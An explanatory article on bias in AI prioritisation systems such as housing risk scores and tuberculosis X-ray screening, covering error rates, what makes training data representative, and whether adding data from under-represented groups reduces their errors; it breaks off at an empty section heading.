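# Representative training data and the fairness of AI systems that set priorities

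## What is a prioritisation system, and where can bias enter it?

A prioritisation system scores or orders people, cases or causes so that limited help or attention goes to some of them first. In many emergency departments, a triage nurse grades each arrival on a five-level scale, the Emergency Severity Index, and the grade determines who sees a doctor next. Housing services rank homeless households for the few homes they can offer. Courts sort defendants by their estimated risk of reoffending, and child protection agencies choose which families to investigate. Staff have long made these decisions by judgement, often guided by a standard form, and many now also see a computer-generated score.

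The simplest systems are point scales that people write by hand. Many homelessness services in the United States used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that covers self-harm, drug use and other sensitive matters. In Los Angeles, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a client's answers add up to a total between 0 and 17, and a total of 8 or more gives the client priority for permanent supportive housing. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) notes as an advantage of such sums that a person can see how each answer changes the total and can catch a nonsensical result. But inaccurate or incomplete answers can make the total misleading. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dropped the questionnaire in 2020 partly because the result depended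 on what a person in crisis remembered and was willing to tell, according to its *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced it with a trained risk score, in which a computer works out from past cases how much each fact should count. The Allegheny model uses county records of shelter stays, medical treatment, criminal charges and benefits. It estimates the chance of four events in the next twelve months if the person stays without housing: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and further homelessness. People still wrote part of the formula that combines these estimates into a score from 1 to 10. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), homelessness makes up half the score and each of the other events a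 sixth.

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on very large text collections to predict text, then adjusted with human or automated feedback. It can rank people without a table of local cases. A member of staff writes out the cases and what should count as urgent, and the model answers in words. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, describe growing interest in using LLMs this way for housing and emergency care. Because the answers change with the order and length of a list, they had the models compare people two at a time, then combined the comparisons into a ranking. The Borda count, a classical way to combine them, orders people by how many comparisons each one wins. A list of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so a sizeable service would have to compare only a sample of them.

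### From a referral to a place

A county care service might receive 1,000 referrals a year and have 100 places in a home-support programme. The managers want to know whether each person will come to serious harm at home in the next twelve months without support. This is the target. No database records it, but the hospital's database records emergency admissions, so the developers use "admitted as an emergency within a year of referral" as a substitute. This recorded value, which the model will learn to predict, is the label. The facts available on the day of referral, such as age, earlier admissions and prescriptions, are the features.

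The developers take several thousand old referrals whose twelve months have passed and set some aside for testing. On the rest, a training program adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new referral, the finished model returns an estimated risk, say 30%. Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that nobody can measure risk in an individual. A model can only estimate it from other people who resemble the individual in the chosen features, and a different choice of features often gives the same person a very different risk.

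The service sorts the 1,000 scores and draws a line under the hundredth, because it has capacity for 10% of the people scored. This cut-off has no medical meaning. With money for fifty more places, the line would drop even though nobody's health had changed. The person in place 101 may have missed out by a fraction of a percentage point. Finally, a coordinator reads the files and makes the offers. In Allegheny, too, the score ranks the waiting list, a member of staff decides whom to refer, and colleagues can discuss a case when the score does not fit what the person has told them.

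The offers then change the next round of records. If home support works, many of the people at greatest risk will not be admitted that year, and a model retrained on their records would associate their risk factors with low risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services faced this problem when it updated its score. It trained the new version only on people who had not received housing (18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024) and gave more weight to those who had been likely to receive it. The score therefore estimates a person's risk if the county does *not* house them.

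### Counting the errors

A cut-off turns a score into a yes/no prediction. The service treats the top 100 as people who will come to harm without support and the other 900 as people who will not. Suppose we knew that 200 of the 1,000 would come to harm without support. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is then 20%.

| | Would come to harm | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
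| Offered a place | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not offered a place | 140 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The usual error rates have different denominators, as Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani explain in *Bias and Fairness*. The false positive rate is 5%, or 40 of the 800 people who would have been safe. The false negative rate is 70%, or 140 of the 200 who would have come to harm. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is 60%, or 60 of the 100 who got an offer. In this table, 40% of offers went to people who did not need them. That share is eight times the false positive rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

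Most of the 70% false negative rate comes from the shortage of places. A hundred places can reach at most half of 200 people, so even a perfect score would miss 50%. Real services face the same limit. In Allegheny's tests, homelessness followed within a year in 58% of the assessments that scored 10, against 32% of all assessments, so the score does identify people at higher risk. Yet assessments that scored 10 accounted for only 16% of all the cases in which homelessness followed, which makes a false negative rate of 84%.

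To look for unfairness, researchers calculate these rates separately for groups of people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or place of residence. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can make all the rates equal across groups at once.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers who study these systems do not agree on what "bias" means. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, use the word for a difference in predictions between groups. Paulus and Kent use it for faults in data, sampling and design that may make a model work worse for some subgroup. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use an older and more neutral sense, deviation from a standard, and add that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. Most arguments about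 prioritisation involve three senses of bias, each of which can occur without the others: a systematic statistical error, a difference between groups, and a moral wrong.

Suppose the care service's developers trained their model on files from an unusually hard winter, and it now overstates everyone's risk by five percentage points. That is a systematic statistical error. But the order of the list stays the same, so the same 100 people get places and no individual or group is worse off.

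Suppose the estimates are correct, and patients over 85 come to harm twice as often as patients of 70. The older patients will get more of the places. This difference between the groups involves no error, and few people would call it wrong. Other cases are harder to judge. When Allegheny added future homelessness to its score, women's share of the single people with the top score fell from 30% to 23%. The department attributes this to a real difference in risk, since 38% of the men it assessed became homeless again within a year, compared with 26% of the women. Whether the change is fair depends on what the housing is for.

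A decision can be unfair even when every estimate is right and town and village patients get places at the same rate. For example, if two patients tie for the hundredth place and the coordinator gives it to the one whose brother sits on the county council, that is favouritism.

In practice, statistical error, group difference and injustice often occur together. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Where police target a racial minority, arrest records overstate that group's share of offending, which is a bias in all three senses. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical error but, in their view, not the moral objection, because crime rates would still reflect social conditions and decisions about what to define as a crime. Danks and London suggest that the developers of a healthcare model might deliberately train it on data that do not match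 the present population, accepting a statistical bias to avoid prolonging an existing injustice.

### Ranked first for help, ranked first for investigation

When a doctor estimates a patient's risk of heart disease to decide whether to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, both want the estimate to be accurate. An estimate that is too high leads to needless pills, and one that is too low leads to a missed treatment. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar. A decision is polar when one end of the scale is better for everyone scored. For example, every defendant is better off with a low predicted risk of reoffending, and every patient waiting for an organ is better off near the top of the list. Faulty data can cause harm in both kinds of decision. In polar decisions, people also have competing claims, because giving a place to one person means refusing it to another. Paulus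 and Kent locate the problem of fairness in these competing claims, and an accurate model does not remove it.

Polarity depends on the decision, though, and the same number can inform several decisions. Paulus and Kent mention the equations that estimate kidney function, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to rank patients on transplant lists. In Allegheny's score, a high predicted chance of a jail booking raises a homeless person's priority for housing, but the same estimate would count against that person in a bail hearing.

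Paulus and Kent therefore split polar decisions into positive ones, where people want to rank high because a high rank brings a scarce service, and negative ones, where it brings something coercive, such as a child abuse inquiry or involuntary commitment. Which error harms the people being ranked depends on the kind of decision. Rodolfa and colleagues advise looking first at false negatives when a programme assists people and at false positives when it punishes them. In the care service's table, the people with a grievance are the 140 who needed a place and got none. The 40 who got a place without needing it are not harmed, although each fills a place that one of the 140 could have had. If the table instead described 1,000 families, 100 investigations and 200 cases of real neglect, the people with a grievance would be the 40 families investigated for no reason. The 140 missed cases would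 harm children, whom the ranking does not treat as people with a claim.

Whether a bias harms or benefits a group also depends on what the system is used for. If a model underestimates the risk of people in the villages, they will get fewer care places when it is used to allocate care, but would face fewer inspections if it were used to select households for fraud checks.

### The entry points

Bias can enter at five points between the first record and the final offer. The examples use the invented care service, with townspeople and villagers as the groups.

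| Entry point | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is recorded | Village doctors refer fewer patients, so the files hold few villagers |
| What is recorded | A fall enters the file only if an ambulance came |
| What is predicted | Villagers live far from the hospital, so equal harm leads to fewer admissions |
| Where the cut-off falls | Many villagers in need rank just below place 100 |
| How staff use the score | The coordinator moves up patients whose relatives telephone |

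Correcting bias at one point in a system may do nothing about bias that enters at another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. One has a smile detector that too often misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates too few women as suitable for a job. Collecting more files on women does not help him, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. A well-known American health algorithm had this second kind of fault, because it used medical costs as its label for medical need.

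Some of the entry points are easy to overlook. Rodolfa and colleagues warn of software that drops records with "special characters" while loading a database, which excludes everyone with an accent in their name. In Allegheny, about 5% of applicants have too little data on file for the model to score, so the county uses a shorter questionnaire for them. Checking the scored population also cannot reveal who was left out of it. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about courts, where a risk score may treat all arrested people alike without addressing whom the police arrest.

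The choice of cut-off can affect how much errors differ between groups. In one of their projects, Rodolfa and colleagues found large differences by age and race in the share of wrong selections among the 150 people with the highest scores, which was as many as the programme could handle. Among the top 1,000, the differences were much smaller and precision was only slightly lower. One possible remedy was therefore to draw the 150 by lot from the top 1,000.

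At the last step, a score can do harm that has little to do with its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, only some of which included an estimated risk of reoffending. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4%. For relatively poor defendants, it raised the probability from 45.8% to 61.2%. The estimates reversed which group the judges treated more harshly. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this, because the reversal came from how the judges interpreted the estimates.

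## When is training data representative, and how is that measured?

If few village patients reach a care service, its records will mostly describe patients from the town. A hospital thinking of buying the service's model might ask whether the training data were representative. The developers could honestly say yes, meaning that the data reflect the service's patients, when the hospital was asking about everyone who needs care.

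Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the ambiguity of "representative" to early survey statistics. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-planned sample, an "approximate miniature" of the population, could replace a full census. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. By the 1920s most statisticians accepted sampling but disagreed about how to do it. Some matched the sample to known facts about the population, such as its mix of occupations, while others selected people at random. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman argued for random selection and applied the word "representative" to the method instead of the sample. In his sense, a representative method can deliberately produce a sample with too many people from one group, provided the statisticians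 know everyone's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards.

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller reviewed how writers used the term and found six uses.

| Use | What the writer means |
|---|---|
| Acclaim | The data are good (no evidence given) |
| No selective forces | Nothing favoured or kept out particular people |
| Miniature | Groups have the same proportions as in the population |
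| Typical case | One example stands for its group |
| Coverage | Every relevant group appears, in whatever proportion |
| Placeholder | The writer will describe the sampling method later |

AI researchers still use all six meanings of "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 appealed to coverage and 25 to the miniature, with some appealing to both, and 12 simply asserted that their data were representative. Researchers have continued to use the terms inconsistently. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) says random selection gives the greatest "coverage" because its proportions come closest to those of the full dataset, which makes it a miniature. Conversely, *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*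 (2026) defines "representativeness" as coverage of common features.

### One population, two samples

Suppose 90% of the people in the care service's area live in the town (group A) and 10% in the villages (group B). Without support, 18% of the townspeople and 38% of the villagers would come to harm within a year, an overall base rate of 20%. The service can collect 1,000 files. A miniature of the population would contain 900 town files and 100 village files, while a sample designed for coverage might contain 500 of each.

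| | Miniature | Coverage sample |
|---|---|---|
| Town files / village files | 900 / 100 | 500 / 500 |
| Expected share of files showing harm | 20% | 28% |
| The same share after weighting | 20% | 20% |
| Margin of error, whole population | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| Margin of error, town | ±2.5 points | ±3.4 points |
| Margin of error, villages | ±9.5 points | ±4.3 points |

The margins come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate of harm and n the number of files. With only 100 village files, the estimate for the villages could easily come out at 29% or at 47%. The coverage sample halves that uncertainty, but its raw average overstates harm in the area as a whole. Weighting corrects the average by counting each town file 1.8 times (90% divided by 50%) and each village file 0.2 times. This works only because the service recorded where people live and knows the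 true shares.

The miniature is the better choice for a manager who wants to know how many places the area needs, but a developer who wants to learn which villagers are at risk should prefer the 500/500 dataset. In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's test on American census data, models trained on a coverage sample predicted incomes slightly worse in California, where the data came from, and better in most other states. Chasalow and Levy point out that the phrase "representation bias" has the same ambiguity. Some researchers use it for a sample with the wrong proportions, which describes the 500/500 dataset. Others use it when small groups get worse predictions even though the proportions are right, which is probably true of the 900/100 dataset.

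### Measuring what a dataset contains

The simplest check compares a group's share of the data with its share of the population. In 2018 a health survey named Vukuzazi began inviting every resident aged 15 or over in part of rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, to a mobile health camp. Gunda, Koole and colleagues (2021) report in *Cohort Profile* that women made up 59% of eligible residents and 68% of participants, a gap of nine percentage points or a ratio of 1.16. The ratio is more informative for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population and 1% of the data, the gap is only one point, but the group's share of the data is half its share of the population.

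Either figure depends on the population chosen for comparison. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compares the languages of 600 conversations from a large public collection of chatbot exchanges with those of internet users. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations and an estimated 25.9% of users. One conversation was in Arabic, compared with about 31 expected from its share of users. A comparison with everyone, including people who are offline, would give different figures.

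A distance combines all the gaps into one number. The easiest to calculate is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. For the 500/500 sample it is (40 + 40)/2, or 40 points, so 40% of the files would have to change group to match the population. For quantities with an order, such as age, statisticians often use the earth mover's distance. It measures the work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil. For weekly hours worked, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a distance from the full data of 0.07 for their miniature and 3.7 for one of their coverage samples.

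A sample meant for coverage needs its own measure, because that large distance is not a defect in it. One candidate is entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the data. It is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are equal in size. The 900/100 sample scores 0.33 and the 500/500 sample scores 0.69. But entropy does not depend on which group is which, so a dataset of 900 villagers and 100 townspeople would also score 0.33.

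Checks on one characteristic at a time can miss unusual combinations, so another method is to train a classifier to tell two datasets apart. The analyst mixes equal numbers of files from each, labels every file with its source, and sets some aside. The classifier learns from the rest and then guesses the source of the files it has not seen. If the datasets are alike, it will be right about half the time. If the two samples of the care service differ only in their mix of town and village, the best rule is to guess "coverage sample" for every village file and "miniature" for every town file. This is right for 50% of the coverage sample and 90% of the miniature, or 70% overall. A higher score would mean that the files also differ in some other way. That difference may be trivial, such as the format of a date, so the analyst has to check which features the classifier used. A score of 50% is only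 weak evidence that the datasets are alike, because a better classifier or an extra feature might have found a difference.

A group can also be present in the right numbers but poorly described. Counting the blank entries for each group is one check. In Vukuzazi's register, education was missing for 0.6% of the people who came to the camp and 1.7% of those who did not, and household wealth was missing for 3.2% and 5.8%, respectively. Counting blanks does not catch wrong entries. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) reports a manual check of text collections in Lombard, a family of language varieties from northern Italy. The text scraped from the web was almost entirely noise, repeated boilerplate or other languages that software had mistaken for Lombard, so counting documents alone would have wrongly suggested that Lombard was covered.

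Totals can also hide gaps in combined groups. A set of 1,000 files could include 500 women, 500 people over 75 and 100 villagers but no older village women, because all the villagers could be men. The analyst has to count every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided their census data by two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories, giving 54 cells. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californian data, or about 280 people in a sample of 31,306, spread over at least six combinations of age and sex. Adding ten districts would raise the number of cells to 540, and many would be empty.

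### How collection leaves people out

South African mobile clinics use AI to screen for tuberculosis. Software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and staff ask people with high scores for a sputum sample. One programme had screened more than 450,000 people by December 2024, according to Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026). In that article, the information systems researcher Rennie Naidoo warns that rural patients may be missing from health data because clinics are hard to reach and records are scattered across unconnected systems. Even well-kept records cover only the patients a clinic finds. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* (Mukherjee, Ndayizigye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lesotho's national programme finds about half of new tuberculosis cases.

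Vukuzazi's organisers aimed to set up the camp within two kilometres of every home so that distance would not keep people away, and fieldworkers delivered personal invitations. Of 36,097 eligible people, 18,041 came. Only 2% of the people contacted refused, but fieldworkers could not reach about a quarter of those eligible, and almost 9,000 others accepted and did not come. Attendance was 58% among women and 39% among men. Those who came were poorer and more often unemployed than those who did not, and more of them had visited a clinic in the past year (53% against 33%). They were also more rural, the opposite of the pattern Naidoo describes for clinic records, so a village camp held on a working day misses different people from a clinic in town.

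The absences matter because the men who did come had a higher rate of tuberculosis than the women. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) analysed the survey's first year. Men were a third of the people X-rayed but half of the 99 confirmed cases. The rate was 1.5% among men and 0.7% among women. Another 406 participants had no X-ray because they were pregnant or could not climb into the van.

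The software was used on a population unlike the one behind its recommended cut-off. Fehr and colleagues took a cut-off of 60, on a scale from 0 to 100, from studies in clinical settings. In a pilot, it flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that a radiologist judged abnormal. They lowered it to 25, which caught 85% but sent most participants for a sputum test. Of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 79 had no symptoms. The researchers suspect that screening finds the disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see, whereas the image libraries available for training contain cases diagnosed in clinics. They could not test this because the manufacturer has not published the make-up of its training data.

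Using images from the same region would not guarantee a match, because two collections with different populations could both be described as "southern African screening data". Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, tested a similar product on 1,890 X-rays. In that collection, 91.5% of people had symptoms and 63% were men, compared with 10.7% and 33% in the KwaZulu-Natal data.

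The need for consent narrows a dataset further, and it narrows some kinds of data more than others. In South Africa's 2017 national HIV survey, 93.6% of eligible people agreed to an interview but only 61.1% gave blood, according to *The HIV Epidemic in South Africa*. Women gave blood more often than men (64.3% against 57.7%), and people on farms more often than people in cities. A model trained on the blood results would learn from a narrower group than one trained on the interviews.

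Web collections also usually leave out people who are offline, who write in languages the collectors don't want, or who publish only on sites that block automated copying. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examines three large sets of images with English captions. Among captions that indicated a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Much of this imbalance probably comes from the choice of English, because in Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese captions, the most frequent countries were largely those where people speak the language. The number of images of a country correlated only moderately with their variety.

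These percentages are based on place names in captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), a similar audit of five collections, warns that a place name in a caption does not establish where someone took the photograph. A picture captioned "Kenyan coffee" may come from a kitchen in London. The percentages also exclude captions that name no place.

*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorts FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training language models, by region and cultural topic. Every combination of region and topic contained some text, but some regions had more than 100 times as much as others. FineWeb would meet a coverage standard that required only one example from each group, which is a good reason to set a minimum number in advance.

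Filtering also changes the mix of training data, as do publishers who block crawlers. The makers of C4, an older web collection, removed pages using lists of blocked sites and offensive words. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4's English part leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. *Infini-News* (2026) records a drop from mid-2023 in the monthly number of news articles in the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web. Publishers blocking its crawler are a plausible cause, though nobody has yet checked this site by site.

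### Writing it down

Someone who downloads the finished dataset can't see most of these gaps. In 2021 Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "Datasheets for Datasets", which lists questions for a dataset's makers to answer, including whether the data are a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative and how they checked. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would also have the makers state which sense of "representative" they mean, for which population, and with what measurements.

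The STANDING Together recommendations of 2024 cover health data. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, one part is for people who compile datasets and the other for people who use them. Both groups write a short statement on how they dealt with each item, rather than ticking boxes. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which sets out the recommendations, describes an openly documented limitation as a strength of a dataset.

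There is little evidence on whether people follow such guidance. The best comes from Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's review of 140 papers, 108 of which were from NeurIPS, a conference that required documentation and recommended datasheets. All 108 described how they had sampled. Ten still claimed to be representative without giving a reason, and one of these claims, about "all the possible temporal-sensitive information", appeared in the datasheet itself. So a requirement can produce documentation, but the answers may be poor. Comparable figures for STANDING Together are hard to find, and free-text statements will be harder to count than ticked boxes. Commercial developers may publish nothing, as with the tuberculosis software.

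### Which population, and which groups?

Every measure above compares the data with a population, and choosing that population involves judgement. In the 1920s Helen and Robert Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, as a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". As Chasalow and Levy recount, the Lynds wanted a city with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated their book as a portrait of the country.

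Developers sometimes don't know which population their system will serve. A company that sells a screening tool abroad, for example, cannot list its future patients. Even if the training data perfectly matches today's patients, that does not show how well the tool will perform in another population, according to *Predictive Representativity* (2025). Even in one place, the data stops matching the population as people move, age and change their habits.

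Data often do not record which group each person belongs to. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from a South African national survey, but could not compare ethnic groups because the study had not collected ethnicity. HIV status was also unknown for 19% of the people. Similarly, *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, cautions that a language label does not show which country a text represents. A text labelled Portuguese, for instance, could represent Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique.

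People also disagree about how to define the groups. The carefully edited Lombard collections look adequate if Lombard counts as one language, but they contain almost nothing in its eastern varieties. The STANDING Together recommendations leave each team to define the groups that matter locally, and do not list race or ethnicity as fixed attributes because the meaning of such categories varies so much between cultures. As a result, two hospitals can both follow the recommendations and report figures that aren't comparable.

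## Does more data from an under-represented group make a model fairer?

A developer who finds too few village files in a training set will usually want to collect more. The best-known case for doing so comes from face analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru (*Gender Shades*, 2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist graded their skin types. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The products mislabelled between 6.3% and 12.1% of all the portraits. They mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

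The companies had not published their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not show that it contained too few darker-skinned women. They did test a rival explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs, by looking at the South African portraits alone. These had consistent lighting and showed people with both light and dark skin, and the same pattern appeared.

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after the results came out, companies collected extra data on the groups their products served badly. Errors for those groups fell and overall accuracy often rose, so accuracy for the minority could improve without falling for the majority. But the new versions of the products may also have differed from the old ones in other ways, and nobody outside the companies could tell how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

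### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's error into variance, bias and noise. Suppose the care service trained its model many times, each time on a new random sample of files. With only 100 village files in each sample, the models would often give different results for the same villager. Variance is the error that comes from which files happen to be in the sample.

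Averaging all these models would cancel out the errors due to chance but leave others. If risk climbs steadily with age in the town but jumps at 80 in the villages, a model that can only fit straight lines will get villagers' risk wrong however many files it is trained on. "Bias" here has the narrow statistical meaning of error caused by an unsuitable type of model.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same features. For example, two villagers may have identical files even though a neighbour checks on one of them every day and nobody visits the other. No model can distinguish between them until somebody records the visits.

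For squared errors, the parts simply add up:

error of a group = noise + bias + variance

The gap in error between two groups is therefore the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. For yes/no predictions, some signs in the sum change, because a random fluctuation can turn a wrong answer into a right one. More files of the same kind reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and new features reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if one group's outcomes are noisier, a model without new information can equalise the groups' errors only by making avoidable ones.

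A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled training data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, they are defined by reference to the best possible classifier for the task, which nobody normally has. A developer can estimate the two together by training on larger and larger samples, plotting the error, and finding the level where the curve flattens.

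Chen and colleagues tested this with American census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited records, false negative rates would still differ by about four percentage points and false positive rates by about eight. The gap in false negative rates was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suspect that the recorded features explained men's salaries better in these jobs. If so, describing the jobs in more detail would help more than adding people to the data.

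Group size was a poor guide to who got the worst predictions in a model that predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients.

### The best share for a small group

If a service can afford 1,000 files, how many should come from the villages? Rolf and colleagues start from a formula for the error in group g:

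error ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_g | Number of training files from group g |
| n | Number of training files from all groups |
| σ_g² | Size of the error that only the group's own files can reduce |
| τ_g² | Size of the error that files from any group can reduce |
| p, q | How fast those two errors shrink as files accumulate |
| δ_g | Error that remains however many files there are |

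The model can use town files to learn how age affects risk everywhere, which reduces the second term, but it needs village files to learn how living ten miles from a shop affects risk.

Let γ_g be group g's share of the population and α_g its allocation, meaning its share of the training set. The average error across the population is the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by γ_g. With n fixed, changing the mix affects only the first term of each group's error, so the best mix minimises the sum of γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p).

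At the best mix, swapping a few town files for village files must gain the villagers exactly as much as it costs the town. Otherwise a further swap would lower the average. Differentiating the sum shows that the benefit of a slightly larger share is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)). Setting this equal for all groups gives

best α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all groups

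The total number of files cancels out. Suppose villagers make up 10% of the population, σ is the same in both groups, and p = 1, which makes the exponent one half. The square roots of the population shares, 0.1 and 0.9, are 0.316 and 0.949, so the villages' share of the files should be 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949) = 0.25. The service should take 250 of its 1,000 files from the villages, two and a half times their share of the population.

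The next table sets σ² at 10 and shows only the error that depends on a group's own files, in percentage points.

| Village / town files | Villagers | Townspeople | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 250 / 750 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 500 / 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a manager who cares only about average error has a reason to over-sample the villages, because the first few hundred files from a group reduce the model's error more than later ones. But the mix with the lowest average error still leaves villagers with three times the error of townspeople. A manager who wants equal errors would choose 500 files from each group and accept a slightly worse average. If σ² were four times as large for villagers, the share of village files that minimizes average error would rise from 25% to 40%.

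Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in the training data for five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions, book reviews and census records. They kept the total amount of data fixed and changed each group's share from none to all. Over a broad middle range, the average error hardly changed, while each group's own error often changed considerably. For skin lesions, the average error rose sharply only when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than a fifth of the images. A developer can therefore often choose a mix that favours the worse-served group without raising the average error much.

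The exact percentages are much less reliable. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to their data, p ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54. With equal σ, the best share for a 10% minority would then be between 10% and 19%. The fitted p also differed between groups in the same dataset, but the formula for the best share assumes that all groups have the same p.

They then tried to plan a collection of 40,000 book reviews from a pilot sample of 5,000, this time aiming to minimize error in the genre where the model did worst. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes beat both equal and proportional shares, but a real project has only one pilot, which could easily produce a bad recommendation.

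### When the mix makes little difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why some groups depend on their own data so much more than others. They gave trained models further training on 11 mixes of data, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total amount of data the same. They repeated this for characteristics such as age, sex and type of image in chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments. For each characteristic, they measured how steeply a group's accuracy changed with its share of the data.

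The slopes ran from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share of the data goes from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its further training had included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on photographs from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

The usual explanations did not account for the difference. Groups that were rare in the original training data did not consistently gain more from a larger share, and neither did groups that the original model served badly. Alloula and colleagues propose a "latent separation hypothesis". A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and its last layer draws a boundary between the classes. A boundary learned from men will also work for women if sick men and sick women end up in the same region,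 but the model needs examples of both if they end up far apart.

For example, in one test a model classified red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Removing one colour from the further training made almost no difference, but removing the low digits made the model much worse at them, because it has to represent a 2 and an 8 differently even though both are even.

Alloula and colleagues measured separation as the total variation distance between the representations of two groups with the same label. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, changing the mix of groups in the training data can alter accuracy in either group by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. If ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy is unchanged, accuracy in either group can rise or fall by at most four percentage points.

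A small separation between groups guarantees that the mix of training data matters little, but a large separation does not prove that the mix matters much. The evidence for that comes from correlations, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained whole models. When they trained a model to separate its groups less, the separation fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This fits the hypothesis, though the slope was already close to zero.

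Measuring separation could help a hospital decide where to spend its money. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three points. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse low separation to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups. A comparison of white with non-white patients may hide a smaller group for which the mix does matter, and estimates of separation tend to be too high when a group has few records. Their main experiments swapped files without changing the total number, so they do not show whether adding files would help.

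### Adding records from other hospitals

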